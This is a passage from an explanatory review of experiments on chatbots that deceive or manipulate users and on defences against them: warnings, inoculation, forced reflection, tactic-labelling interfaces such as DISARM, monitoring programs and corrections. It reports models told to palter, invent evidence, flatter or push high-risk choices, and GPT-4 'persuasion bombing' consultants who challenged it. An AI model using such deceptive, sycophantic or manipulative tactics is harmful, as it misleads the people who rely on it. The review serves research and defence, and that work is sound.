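The closest test is *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026), a preregistered experiment with 150 people. Participants planned a trip and researched a work presentation with a chatbot that followed a manipulative script. It might flatter them, favour one brand or slip in content they hadn't asked for. A separate program, shown as an animated dog, monitored the conversation. Whenever the program detected manipulation, one group received a warning and a prompt to reflect, while another received the warning but had to write a response.

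| Group | Share of manipulative recommendations followed |
|---|---|
| No intervention | 71.7% |
| Warning with a prompt to reflect | 53.7% |
| Warning with a forced response | 63.0% |

The only warning that clearly reduced compliance was the one with a prompt to reflect. Two more groups received a briefing about manipulation before the chat instead of warnings during it, and neither did clearly better than the group with no intervention.

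The 18-point drop is encouraging, but the warning alone may have caused it, because no group received the prompt to think without a warning, or the warning without either a prompt or a forced response. With about 30 people per group, the fall from 71.7% to 63.0% with forced responses could be due to chance (p = .147), and so could the difference between the two warned groups (p = .194). Having to write a response might distract people from the conversation, but the experiment is too small to show that it did.

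These percentages cover only recommendations that contained manipulation. They would fall just as far if the warnings made people reject all the chatbot's advice, so they don't measure discernment. The manipulation also didn't always involve a false explanation. A chatbot can steer people by repeatedly recommending one brand, without saying anything untrue.

Participants could flag messages they found manipulative, but 80% never flagged a manipulative one, and the group that resisted best didn't report noticing more manipulation than the others. People who were less susceptible to misinformation flagged more messages, yet they followed the manipulative recommendations about as often as everyone else. An instruction to look for flaws is meant to help people notice them, but these results suggest that noticing manipulation is partly separate from resisting it. But people may have noticed more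 manipulation than they flagged.

### Forced steps and ordinary AI errors

Most research on forced steps concerns AI systems that make mistakes without anyone intending to mislead. The usual aim is to reduce overreliance, or accepting the AI's output when it is wrong.

In 2021, before chatbots were in wide use, Buçinca and colleagues ran an influential experiment, which Danry and colleagues summarise in their 2025 paper on deceptive explanations. People made decisions about healthy food with help from an AI, and three forcing functions limited their access to its recommendations so that they had to do some of the thinking themselves. This significantly reduced overreliance on the AI, but people found it more mentally demanding.

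Later results are mixed. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing functions failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced into psychiatric judgements of violence risk. They failed especially among people who scored low on need for cognition, a measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. If that holds more widely, forcing functions may be least effective for the people who need them most.

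Ghosh and colleagues had better results with 214 people who used an AI for writing tasks. The AI produced a plan and a draft. Before reading the draft, one group answered short questions about the plan's unstated assumptions, another answered questions about how the result would change if a key step were different, a third answered both kinds, and a control group answered neither.

Questions about assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without adding to people's mental load. Asking both these and what-if questions seemed no better and may have been worse. Participants thought the what-if questions were more helpful, so people may be poor judges of which prompts improve their thinking.

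The effort of checking may explain some of these differences. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite five studies, with 731 people in total, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. A question about assumptions makes checking easier because it narrows down where to look. Someone who has to wait before reading about freeze-drying still doesn't know how much greenhouse gas vaccine factories emit, so the wait doesn't make checking easier.

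Answering first is not enough to stop a deceptive explanation from misleading people. The first rating in the headline and conspiracy experiments effectively forced people to answer before they saw the explanation, and their beliefs still moved towards falsehoods. Answering first may still have weakened the deception, because these experiments had no comparison group that skipped the first rating. If it did, the results in earlier sections underestimate how far deceptive explanations would move people who hadn't yet formed a view.

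### Spotting flawed arguments with an AI that asks questions

Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me*, tested explanations framed as questions. They asked 204 people to judge whether short arguments on socially divisive subjects were logically valid. Participants received either no feedback, an ordinary explanation from an AI, or a question from the AI based on the same kind of information.

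Microsoft's *AI-framed questioning*, a page of design guidance, reproduces one of the items. The argument is that government action cannot bring about equality of opportunity, and its only support is that Britain eventually repealed a 2010 equality bill. The AI asks whether the failure of one bill means that no other government action could succeed. It doesn't mention a fallacy or give a verdict, but the wording makes the problem easy to notice.

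People who received questions identified flawed arguments better than people who received ordinary explanations or no feedback. Business Digest's *Don't believe everything AI tells you* gives figures for a single item, which claimed that violent video games cause aggression because one player stabbed another after losing a match. About 70% of people spotted the flaw with the question, compared with 50% without it. That account doesn't make clear whether the group without the question received an ordinary explanation or no feedback, and the result for one item may differ considerably from the average.

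The AI in this experiment was always correct. Anyone who agreed with all of its ordinary explanations would have scored 100%, so the people who read them must sometimes have rejected or misunderstood good advice. The questions may have helped by making people reason for themselves. They may instead have led people to agree with the AI more often, perhaps because a hint is less irritating than a correction. Either effect would raise accuracy when the AI is right, but if it were wrong, better reasoning would protect people and greater agreement would mislead them.

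The reported gain is for flawed arguments, but a question such as "Does it follow?" might make people suspicious of every argument, including valid ones. They would then catch more flaws without getting better at telling valid arguments from flawed ones. According to the project's web page, MIT Media Lab's *AI Systems that Use Questioning to Improve Critical Thinking*, the questions also made people want more information before making up their minds, which could reflect either careful thought or general doubt.

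Questions may have a further benefit if people learn from them. MIT Media Lab's *Does using AI help us learn or just get quick answers?* describes a study in which 67 people judged news items over four weeks. In each of three sessions, they rated some items alone, discussed them with a chatbot, and then rated new items alone. The chatbot raised their accuracy by about 21 percentage points on the items they discussed. But by the fourth week, they were worse at judging new items alone after using the chatbot than they had been at the start, mainly because they missed more of the fake news.

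People tended to show better unaided judgement after conversations in which the chatbot asked focused questions, and worse judgement after those in which it gave away the answer. This is only a correlation, and people who were already thinking hard may have replied in ways that led the chatbot to ask more questions.

### Leading questions from a deceptive system

A deceptive system could ask questions too. For the vaccine headline, it might ask, "If freeze-drying uses a lot of energy, and energy production is the largest source of greenhouse gases, what does that suggest about vaccines?" This is paltering in the form of a question, which leaves the reader to draw the false conclusion. People may also be less suspicious of a conclusion they seem to have reached themselves.

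The sceptical question from the 2023 experiment can also lead people to doubt true claims. Suppose an AI asks about the Chipotle headline, "If one newspaper reported rats in a restaurant, does it follow that rats overran it?" It doesn't strictly follow, because newspapers make mistakes. But almost everything people know about the news rests on evidence short of proof, so a reader who treats that gap as a reason for disbelief can be led to reject almost any true headline.

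The 2023 experiment couldn't measure this risk because its AI never asked a misleading question. Microsoft recommends the technique but warns that measures against overreliance can backfire, and advises developers to test them with their own users. A compulsory wait is safer in one respect, because it doesn't depend on the AI being honest. Questions could have the same advantage if they came from a separate program, as the warnings in *AI Watchdog* did, although people would then have to trust that program.

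### Challenging the model's answer

People can also ask the questions themselves. In Danry and colleagues' hypothetical vaccine scenario (2025), the doubtful reader eventually consults a reputable medical website. The AI replies that the site is incomplete and that its own explanation reflects the latest scientific consensus.

*GenAI as a Power Persuader*, a working paper by Randazzo, Joshi and colleagues, reports something similar among staff of Boston Consulting Group, a management consultancy. The consultants used GPT-4, a 2023 model, to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. According to State of AI, a consultant's website, the researchers chose a task they expected to be too hard for GPT-4. Some consultants checked its facts, pointed out inconsistencies or disagreed with it.

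*How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users*, an article by Walsh from MIT's business school, describes how GPT-4 responded when the consultants pressed it. It first added more statistics and other information to support its original recommendation. When they pressed further, it apologised, praised them and promised to be transparent, but kept the same conclusion. If they still objected, it used a wider mix of arguments, claims to credibility and friendly language. The researchers call this "persuasion bombing".

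Accounts of the study disagree about its size. Walsh refers to 72 consultants, while Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, gives 244. Most likely, 244 people used GPT-4 and 72 of them challenged it, since Walsh describes the 72 as consultants who tried to validate its output. The researchers also logged 4,339 prompts, and an average of about 18 each for 244 people is more plausible than 60 each for 72. Skills4Good AI's *Is AI persuasion bombing you* counts 132 attempts at validation and reports that GPT-4 responded to each by arguing harder.

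A model that is right should defend its answer when a user objects, and one that always gives way is being sycophantic. The consultant study is worrying only to the extent that GPT-4 was wrong, and Stephen Downes, who writes about education and technology, doubts that the business problem had a correct answer. Many of the consultants' messages also asked for clarification or justification, and a model that responds with more supporting reasons is doing what they asked, even if the result looks like a sales pitch.

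The study gives more detail about what GPT-4 wrote than about how it affected the consultants' beliefs. Walsh quotes Randazzo as saying that people are persuaded or "simply beaten down enough" to accept the output, but gives no figure for how many changed their minds. Downes also objects that GPT-4 is an old model. Newer models sometimes concede even when instructed not to. For example, the AI advisers that Jones and colleagues tested often conceded when they had to defend a wrong answer to the sourdough puzzle.

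Nobody had told GPT-4 to deceive in the consultant study, so its mistakes were ordinary ones. The experiments with live chats are better evidence on deliberate deception, because participants could challenge the model as much as they liked. Most of the models Costello and colleagues tested still raised belief in conspiracy theories. Being able to ask hard questions gave participants little protection, though some may have asked few.

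The consultant study recommends checking facts outside the chat and using separate AI systems to criticise the first one's output. Walsh reports no trial of either measure. Checking outside the chat lets people see evidence the model didn't choose, but they still have to think of looking up what it left out.

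## Warnings, inoculation and corrections

People who know that a chatbot is trying to persuade them can discount its argument without finding out what it left out, so a warning takes less effort to act on than a fact-check. But people who have been warned can discount a good argument just as easily. Training might reduce this problem by teaching people to recognize misleading arguments. A correction avoids it by rebutting particular false claims, but it comes after people have read them.

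### Inoculation theory

The psychologist William McGuire developed inoculation theory in the early 1960s by analogy with vaccination. A weakened attack on a belief should help people resist a stronger attack later. As *MALicious INTent Dataset and Inoculating LLMs for Enhanced Disinformation Detection* (2026) explains, an inoculation message combines a threat, which alerts people that a persuasive attack is coming, with refutational preemption, which gives them arguments or tools for answering it. For the vaccine headline, the process might go like this:

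1. A teacher warns a class that they may soon read a scientific-sounding argument blaming vaccines for climate change.
2. The teacher shows them a feeble version: "Freeze-drying uses energy, so vaccines are heating the planet."
3. The students work out what is missing, such as how much energy vaccine makers use compared with other industries.
4. Later they meet the full argument, with its chromatography and carbon monoxide, and ask the same question about it.

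The training is useful only if it carries over to arguments that the class didn't practise on. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (Komissarov, 2026), a proposal for teaching people about AI, cites a 2010 meta-analysis that found it does. McGuire's work and the meta-analysis also found that practice at refuting attacks protects people better than extra support for what they already believe. Komissarov classes telling students that "AI hallucinations exist" as the weaker kind of protection, and argues that they need to experience being fooled. The evidence for this is informal observation of Komissarov's own courses, and the paper describes the idea as untested for AI.

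Many recent programmes use an approach called prebunking, which teaches people about manipulative tactics instead of preparing them for one particular claim. Komissarov describes a field experiment in which about 5.4 million YouTube users saw 90-second videos about tactics such as scapegoating. Viewers became better at identifying manipulative content, but this doesn't necessarily make them better at telling true stories from false ones, because true stories can use emotional language too.

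The evidence on discernment, the ability to tell true from false, is mixed. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 33 experiments (37,075 people) in which inoculation improved discernment without causing general distrust. They also cite five studies (7,286 people) in which training against emotional manipulation helped people spot it, but improved discernment only when the researchers added an accuracy prompt, a reminder to consider whether the content is true.

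### Warning people that a chatbot may be trying to persuade them

A warning alerts people to a threat but doesn't give them practice in resisting it. Orchinik and Rand tested one in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*. They told people that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, that models sometimes make honest mistakes and may present information selectively, and that someone can prompt them to persuade or manipulate.

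In the first experiment, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1, which used facts with some people and emotional appeals with others. The warning reduced movement towards the model's side by 1.8 points out of 100. In the second, 1,216 Americans discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5. The same warning reduced movement by 3.2 points, just short of statistical significance (p = .053). The reduction was 3.5 points (p = .046) in another group that also learned which side the model would argue for. This extra disclosure made no detectable difference, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a modest one.

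Orchinik and Rand's combined estimate is that warnings reduced belief change by 48%, but the true proportion is less certain than that figure suggests. When they pooled the results in points instead of percentages, which weights the results differently, the reduction was 2.1 points, or about a quarter of the average 8.4-point change without a warning. However, the model argued against most people's initial views, so some of the 8.4 points may be regression to the mean, which a warning can't prevent. Warnings could therefore have removed a larger share of the actual persuasion than either estimate suggests.

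The study did not test whether the warning also made accurate arguments less persuasive. General trust in AI fell by only 0.8 points out of 100, which could be chance. But this doesn't rule out such an effect, because people can keep their general trust in AI and still dismiss a sound argument from a particular chatbot.

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) provides the closest evidence. In the study, 1,500 British adults discussed policy issues with a GPT-5.6 model instructed to persuade with facts and evidence and to conceal that aim. One group saw no disclosure, another saw a prominent label saying the content was AI-generated, and a third saw both the label and the chatbot's actual instructions, including the side it would take.

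| Disclosure | Movement towards the chatbot's side |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 points |
| AI label | 13.1 points |
| AI label, persuasive aim and instructions | 6.3 points |

The label probably failed because it told people nothing new. At least 98% of each group, including the one without a label, said afterwards that they had talked to an AI. This is a problem for the AI Act rule that has required chatbots in the European Union to identify themselves as AI since August 2026.

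Telling a chatbot to use facts doesn't guarantee that everything it says is accurate, but much of what this one wrote was presumably true, and the disclosure halved the effect of the whole conversation. People who saw the instructions also found the campaign behind the chatbot less acceptable and wanted stronger penalties for it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that governments might want to use such chatbots to inform the public, and those governments would face the same reaction.

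Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often the AI misleads. In Liu and colleagues' quiz, Claude's truthful arguments raised accuracy by 12.2 points and its deceptive ones lowered it by 15.1. If a warning had halved both effects, to 6.1 and about 7.6 points, it would have improved overall accuracy only if Claude argued for the wrong answer on more than about 45% of questions.

### When a warning changes opinions of the AI but not its influence

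Warnings don't always reduce influence. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people talked to a version of GPT-4o about a real personal conflict, and the chatbot treated whatever they had done as justified. Some saw a banner with a warning that the chatbot might "agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". Compared with people who saw no banner, they trusted the chatbot less and thought it less objective, but they were about as sure that they were in the right and no more willing to repair the relationship.

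Based on the estimates, the banner may have had no effect, or it may have slightly reduced people's belief that they were in the right, by up to about a fifth of a standard deviation. A stronger banner that also mentioned harm to relationships did no better.

This warning may have had less effect than the one in the British experiment because a statement that a chatbot "may" agree with you is vaguer than a copy of its instructions. Another possible explanation is that resisting was harder here. In Orchinik and Rand's experiments, most people could resist by keeping their original opinion, whereas here they had to consider that they had behaved badly. However, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found no evidence that the effect of disclosure depended on whether people already supported the policy, which counts somewhat against this explanation.

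### Teaching people the tactics of misinformation

A general warning doesn't tell people which arguments to doubt. In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) tried to supply that information. They used GPT-4o to label the tactics in 214,646 fact-checked claims in 51 languages, then grouped the tactics into 13 types. Appeals to authority and appeals to emotion each appeared in about 65% of the claims.

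They randomly assigned 749 Americans to one of five briefings:

- no briefing
- an accuracy prompt
- a lesson on the tactics, with practice at identifying them in three claims
- a reminder that a persuasive tactic doesn't make a claim false
- the lesson and the reminder together

Everyone then rated the believability of 7 true claims and 13 false ones written by GPT-4o, on a scale from 1 to 7. Guo and colleagues measured discernment as the gap between a person's average ratings of the true and false claims, which stays the same if the person lowers every rating by the same amount.

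| Change in the gap, compared with no briefing | All claims | Unfamiliar claims |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy prompt | +0.12 (−0.22 to 0.46) | +0.07 (−0.29 to 0.43) |
| Lesson and reminder | +0.23 (not significant) | +0.42 (0.03 to 0.80) |

The combined briefing did not clearly improve discernment across all claims, so the main result is null. It did help with unfamiliar claims, and the researchers had planned in advance to test whether familiarity mattered. The accuracy prompt had no clear effect on discernment, either across all claims or for unfamiliar ones. On unfamiliar claims, the combined briefing beat the accuracy prompt by 0.35 points, but this comparison was exploratory and only borderline significant (p = .050).

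The briefing didn't make people more cynical. Average belief in true claims was 5.08 or 5.09 in all five groups, while the combined briefing lowered belief in false claims by 0.23 points. The reminder may not have been necessary for people, but in a parallel test with AI judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave true claims lower ratings and showed worse discernment when it received the lesson without the reminder.

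There are reasons not to expect much from such lessons. About 85% of people finished the briefings that taught tactics, compared with 92% for the other briefings, so those who finished may have been more motivated. People rated their familiarity with each topic after the briefing, so the briefing could have influenced those ratings. Even after the combined briefing, when people explained their ratings of false claims, only 4.1% of the explanations mentioned a tactic from the lesson.

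The claims also lacked the tailored explanations a chatbot can give. In Yeo and colleagues' experiment, the tactics that worked better than a factual argument were manipulated information and unprovable risks. A lesson can teach people that misinformation often contains invented statistics, but not whether a particular statistic is invented. In the *AI Watchdog* experiment, which did involve live chats, a briefing beforehand made no clear difference.

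### Labelling tactics as they occur

Smith, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, built a chat interface called DISARM that labels replies during the conversation so that people know which ones to doubt. They tested it on 488 people who asked Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite for advice. The researchers had given the model a harmful hidden aim, such as nudging someone who asked about money towards high-risk decisions.

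After the model's third reply, DISARM displayed a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, a tag under each manipulative reply labelled the pressure it used as emotional, cognitive or social. Users could click on the reply to see the relevant words highlighted, with an explanation of the tactic and its possible aim. A summary kept count across the conversation.

People without DISARM moved 15.3 points out of 100 towards the belief the model was promoting, and people with it moved 3.3 points. It isn't clear how much of this large effect came from labelling the tactics, because DISARM also revealed the hidden aims, and Smith and colleagues didn't test the components separately. In the British experiment, disclosing a chatbot's aim and instructions was enough to halve persuasion. Smith and colleagues also had no group with an honest adviser, so we don't know whether people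 would have rejected good advice just as readily if the interface had labelled it manipulative.

The bigger obstacle is knowing what to label. Before each reply, the model planned which tactic and aim to use, and DISARM took its labels from that plan. A real deceptive system is unlikely to provide such a plan. When Smith and colleagues tried to identify tactics from the text alone, two human raters agreed only moderately (0.35 to 0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement), and an AI classifier barely agreed with them (0.01 to 0.11). However, *AI Watchdog* used a classifier that read the conversation, and its warnings helped in one of two versions, so imperfect detection may still be useful.

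False warnings become a serious problem when deception is rare. Suppose a detector catches 90% of deceptive replies and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones. If one reply in a hundred is deceptive, 1,000 replies will produce about 9 correct warnings and 50 false ones, which would give people good reason to ignore the warnings.

People may start to ignore warnings even when the warnings are right. Computer security research has found that people respond less and less to a warning they see repeatedly, which is called habituation. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite evidence that changing a warning's appearance slows habituation, and that people disregard warnings less when the warnings don't interrupt another task. Smith and colleagues designed DISARM with this in mind, so only the first notice is compulsory. But each person used it for a single conversation of seven to ten messages, too short to show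 whether they would still read the tags after a month.

### Correcting false beliefs afterwards

In their conspiracy experiments, Costello and colleagues gave a correction to everyone who had talked to the deceptive model. Participants first read that the AI might have used fabricated information, and confirmed that they understood this. They then talked to a new copy of GPT-4o. The researchers had given this copy the full transcript of the first conversation and the deceptive model's instructions, and told it to identify and rebut each false claim.

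In the first experiment, belief in the theory rose by about 14 points, then fell by 17.7 points after the correction, ending 5.8 points below where it had started. (The rise is adjusted for participants' starting beliefs, which may be why the figures don't add up exactly.) In the experiment with standard GPT-4o, belief ended 3.2 points below its starting level.

The correction more than reversed the increase in belief, but belief fell further, to 12.1 points below its starting level, among people who had heard only the honest case against their theory. So people the AI misled and then corrected still believed their theories about 6 points more than those it had never misled. This may be because the correcting model had to rebut particular claims rather than make the best case against the theory. It would also fit the continued influence effect, in which a false claim still shapes people's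 reasoning after a retraction. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills* (2025) notes that a correction works better when it replaces the false explanation with another one.

Participants gave their final rating immediately after learning that the AI had deceived them, so some may have lowered it partly to show that they had understood. A correction could also push people away from whatever they had last heard. The fourth experiment provides some evidence against this second possibility. Everyone received the correction, including people who had heard the honest case against their theory, and the correction reversed the effect of the deceptive conversations but preserved the effect of the honest ones.

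GPT-4o delivered the corrections in that experiment too, although newer models such as Claude Opus 4.6 had done the persuading. An older model can therefore undo deception by a more capable one, at least with the advantages GPT-4o had. Costello and colleagues told it that the other model had been allowed to invent evidence, and which conclusion that model had promoted. Many of the theories were also famous, and fact-checkers had already investigated them. Outside an experiment, someone first has to discover the deception and work out which claims were false. If the deceptive model used only true statements, there is no false claim to rebut, and the correction has to supply the missing context.

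### Checking technical answers

These results probably don't apply well to people who check technical answers, such as proofs or code. Someone who distrusts a political chatbot can keep their existing opinion, but a person checking an unfamiliar proof may not have one, and rejecting every proof is no better than accepting every one. People who check answers for a living also already know that some will be wrong, so they would learn as little from a general warning as the British participants did from the AI label.

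Lessons about tactics have a different weakness. A proof can be wrong because of one unjustified step and contain no appeal to fear or authority for the reader to recognise. The playbook's benefit for unfamiliar claims is mildly encouraging, but it came from readers recognising the style of misinformation, and a technical error may not have that style. Corrections would work if someone could list the errors, but they would have to check the answer first.

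There is little direct evidence. Ibrahim and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Puppart and Aru which, according to its title, found that a short AI literacy intervention did not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) did not test warnings, but its results suggest that they would need to help people distinguish a model's right answers from its wrong ones. On 122 questions where an AI model had low confidence, seeing the model's answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the model was right and made no clear difference when it was wrong. A general warning to be careful with the model's answers would not have identified which 76 of the 122 were wrong.

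## Whether more capable models deceive more persuasively

GPT-3, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o wrote many of the deceptive arguments described so far, and all three are old by the standards of late 2026. A more capable model might argue for a falsehood more persuasively, deceive in ways that are harder to detect, or refuse to argue for the falsehood at all.

### Attempts, persuasion and detection

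In the earlier version of their conspiracy study, Costello and colleagues split the risk into two factors:

P(AI deceives a person) = P(AI acts deceptively) × P(AI persuades the person, given that it acts deceptively)

Suppose an older model agrees to 90% of requests to argue for a falsehood and convinces 30% of the people it argues with. It deceives 27% of the people it is asked to deceive (0.9 × 0.3). A newer model convinces 60% but agrees to only 20% of requests, so it deceives 12% (0.2 × 0.6). The newer model is twice as persuasive but deceives fewer than half as many people. If someone removes its safeguards and it agrees to every request, it deceives 60%.

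In *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026) asked fifteen models to write paragraphs supporting false claims, with another AI model playing the listener. GPT-5.6 Sol corrected the claim instead in 64% of its paragraphs. When it did support the claim, it persuaded the listener 91% of the time, compared with a median of 63% across the models. Its overall success rate was therefore about 33% (0.36 × 0.91). A model that persuaded at the median rate but supported the claim in 88% of paragraphs, as the most willing model did, would reach 55%. The 91% may overstate how persuasive GPT-5.6 Sol is, because it could have been declining the least believable claims.

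The formula doesn't specify who might detect the deception. If the listener sees through an argument, that usually counts as a failure of persuasion, but a fact-checker or a monitoring program could also catch the deception later. Listeners seem to be bad at detecting it. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost uncorrelated with people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up (r = 0.05). This figure combines humans and several AI models, so it doesn't establish that newer models are harder to catch.

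### Which models agree to argue for falsehoods

Across the fifteen models, the more capable ones declined to support false claims more often (a rank correlation of 0.76, where 1 is a perfect match). But this depends heavily on the developer. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) compares models from late 2025 with ones the same team had tested that August. The earlier models almost always agreed to promote conspiracy theories. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 refused 15–20% of requests about conspiracies or undermining human control, and nearly all requests to promote serious crimes.

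More capable models don't always attempt fewer requests to promote serious crimes. Gemini 3 Pro attempted almost all of them, while its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, attempted 35%. Gemini 3 Pro's rate fell from about 90% to about 25% when the researchers switched it from its low reasoning setting to its high one.

Refusals are also rare when the topic is ordinary politics. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, had seven models argue about immigration and the minimum wage, and the models followed their instructions in almost every conversation. Models may be much less likely to refuse a request for invented statistics about the minimum wage than a request for a case that the Moon landing was faked.

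A model can also use manipulative tactics without being told to. When Akbulut and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro a hidden aim but told it not to deceive anyone, 8.8% of its replies on public policy still contained tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt. This rose to 30.3% when they explicitly told it to manipulate. Yet the two sets of instructions had similar effects on people's beliefs about public policy, so how often a model manipulates is a poor predictor of how well it persuades.

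### Model size, training and accuracy

The Claude arguments that Yeo and colleagues analysed came from Anthropic's *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models* (2024), an early test of whether newer models persuade better. The test covered five models from three generations of Claude. Among both the small and the large models, each generation was more persuasive than the last. Arguments by Claude 3 Opus, the newest large model, did not differ significantly in persuasiveness from those written by humans.

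Each model wrote under four prompts, and the prompt that let it make up facts and sources was the most persuasive overall. But each generation's score averages all four prompts, so the scores don't show whether deceptive writing improved faster than honest writing. In Anthropic's control condition, Claude 2 argued against indisputable facts, such as the freezing point of water, and hardly anyone changed their mind.

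A new generation of models usually differs from the last in both size and training. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tried to separate the effects of the two. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 models and rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100. The researchers gave some of the models identical post-training, the training that turns a raw language model into a chatbot, so these differed mainly in size. They also fact-checked the models' claims.

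| Change | Persuasion (points) | Share of claims that were accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times the training compute | +1.6 | Higher, among models with identical post-training |
| GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.5 | −12.5 points |
| Choosing the reply that a second model predicts will persuade best (open models) | +2.3 | −2.2 points |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | +2.3 | −16 points for the March 2025 GPT-4o |
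| Information about the listener | +0.4 | Not reported |

The two versions of GPT-4o are thought to be about the same size, yet they differed in persuasiveness by more than the 3.2 points predicted from a hundredfold increase in compute. Size had no reliable effect among commercial models, which their developers had trained in different ways. Choosing the most persuasive of at least twelve candidate replies made a small, 8-billion-parameter Llama model roughly as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. Safeguards on the largest models can't prevent this, because anyone can download and modify the small one.

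The more persuasive set-ups mostly worked by making more factual claims. When the March 2025 GPT-4o was told to use evidence, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation instead of fewer than 10, and the accurate share fell from 78% to 62%. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that combining the most persuasive options would produce 22.5 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate, or about seven inaccurate claims. The average set-up made 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate, or about one.

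It's unclear whether the false claims themselves made the model more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to fabricate information, it was no more persuasive than when they told it to use facts. They take this as some evidence that falsehoods are a by-product of making many claims. However, the instruction to fabricate raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so the two sets of conversations were probably very similar. The comparison is therefore weak evidence against Anthropic's result or Yeo and colleagues' finding that manipulated information beat factual arguments.

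### Newer models tested on people

The 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, many of them at the UK government's AI Security Institute, compared AI models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20, with human persuaders across 18,978 conversations. The human persuaders included champion debaters who had researched the issues in advance and could win cash bonuses. The models moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did.

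The debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took a minute and a half, while the models wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the models to human length and speed, the models no longer had a lead over debaters who had since been coached (0.0 points, range −1.7 to 1.6). The number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. The models also used fewer words of extreme certainty than the human persuaders, which is further reason to doubt that such words explained Claude's lead over people in Liu and colleagues' quiz.

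When Chen and colleagues compared newer models on one task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised the share of people on its side by 18.7 percentage points, GPT-5 by 15.6, Gemini 3 by 14.7 and Grok 4 by 11.8. In an earlier experiment, slightly older models achieved a gain of 20.3 points, compared with 13.5 for a real campaign video about immigration. Previous research by some of the same team had found no clear difference between AI and campaign advertisements, which suggests that models have improved.

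The results also complicate the explanation that models persuade by using facts. An instruction to use facts and evidence made Claude Sonnet 4.5 somewhat more persuasive, but the same instruction reduced GPT-5's effect from 20.4 points to 11.0. GPT-4.1 had shown a smaller drop in the earlier experiment. Conversations with more sources and numbers did not shift opinions further.

These studies concern political opinions, and the models weren't told to lie. Costello and colleagues' conspiracy experiments are closer to deliberate deception. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 moved beliefs by about 20 points in each direction on average, compared with about 12 for standard GPT-4o. If the newer models really are more persuasive, they improved about as much at arguing for the truth as at arguing for falsehoods. But their results come from a separate experiment, in which the models wrote about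 twice as many words per conversation and the participants were more than ten years younger on average.

Google compared Gemini 3 Pro with Gemini 2.5 Pro and reported no evidence that the newer model was more effective at manipulation. Kowal and colleagues point out that the odds of changing people's beliefs roughly doubled on average with Gemini 3 Pro, but that the test was too small to rule out chance. They think Gemini 3 Pro probably is more effective. Because the test was so imprecise, Google's result gives little reassurance.

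### Why the older results don't form a trend

The experiments on GPT-3, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o have too little in common to establish a trend across the three models.

| Model | What people saw | Who took part | Effect of deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (Danry and colleagues) | One selected paragraph about a false headline | People rating assigned headlines | 0.68 points of movement on a scale from 1 to 5 |
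| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Liu and colleagues) | A live chat about a quiz question | Quiz takers paid for right answers | 15.1 percentage points less accuracy |
| Standard GPT-4o (Costello and colleagues) | A live chat about a conspiracy theory | People unsure about a theory they chose | 11.9 points more belief on a scale from 0 to 100 |

The GPT-3 result is not good evidence that GPT-3 is more persuasive than GPT-4o, although it converts to a higher figure, 17 points on a 100-point scale. The GPT-3 figure counts movement in either direction, and the researchers had picked the best explanations by hand. The format also matters a lot. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a single written message.

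Even one team's results can be hard to compare. Chen and colleagues tested Grok 4 on the same two issues in both of their experiments. Its effect was about 15 points in the first and 12 in the second, where it always argued against the participant's existing view.

Dementaviciute and colleagues ran nine published tests on the same fifteen models to measure how much the choice of task matters. Seven models came first on at least one test. Among the eight reliable tests, the average correlation between rankings was only 0.25, and for the five most advanced models it was zero. Claude Fable 5.1 was in the top two on four of the five tests of honest persuasion and in the bottom two on all three reliable tests of manipulation, partly because it often refused. Most of these tests used a simulated listener, and Anthropic found in 2024 that models' judgements of persuasiveness didn't match people's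 well.

A proper test would randomly assign people from one pool to older and newer models. Every model would argue for the same falsehoods, with the same format and instructions, and everyone would use the same rating scale. Each model would also argue for the truth to some people, to show whether newer models are better at deceiving or just better at arguing. The researchers would count refusals separately and compare persuasiveness only on claims that every model defended. Running the test with and without a word limit would show how much of any improvement came from writing more.

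### A ceiling or continued growth

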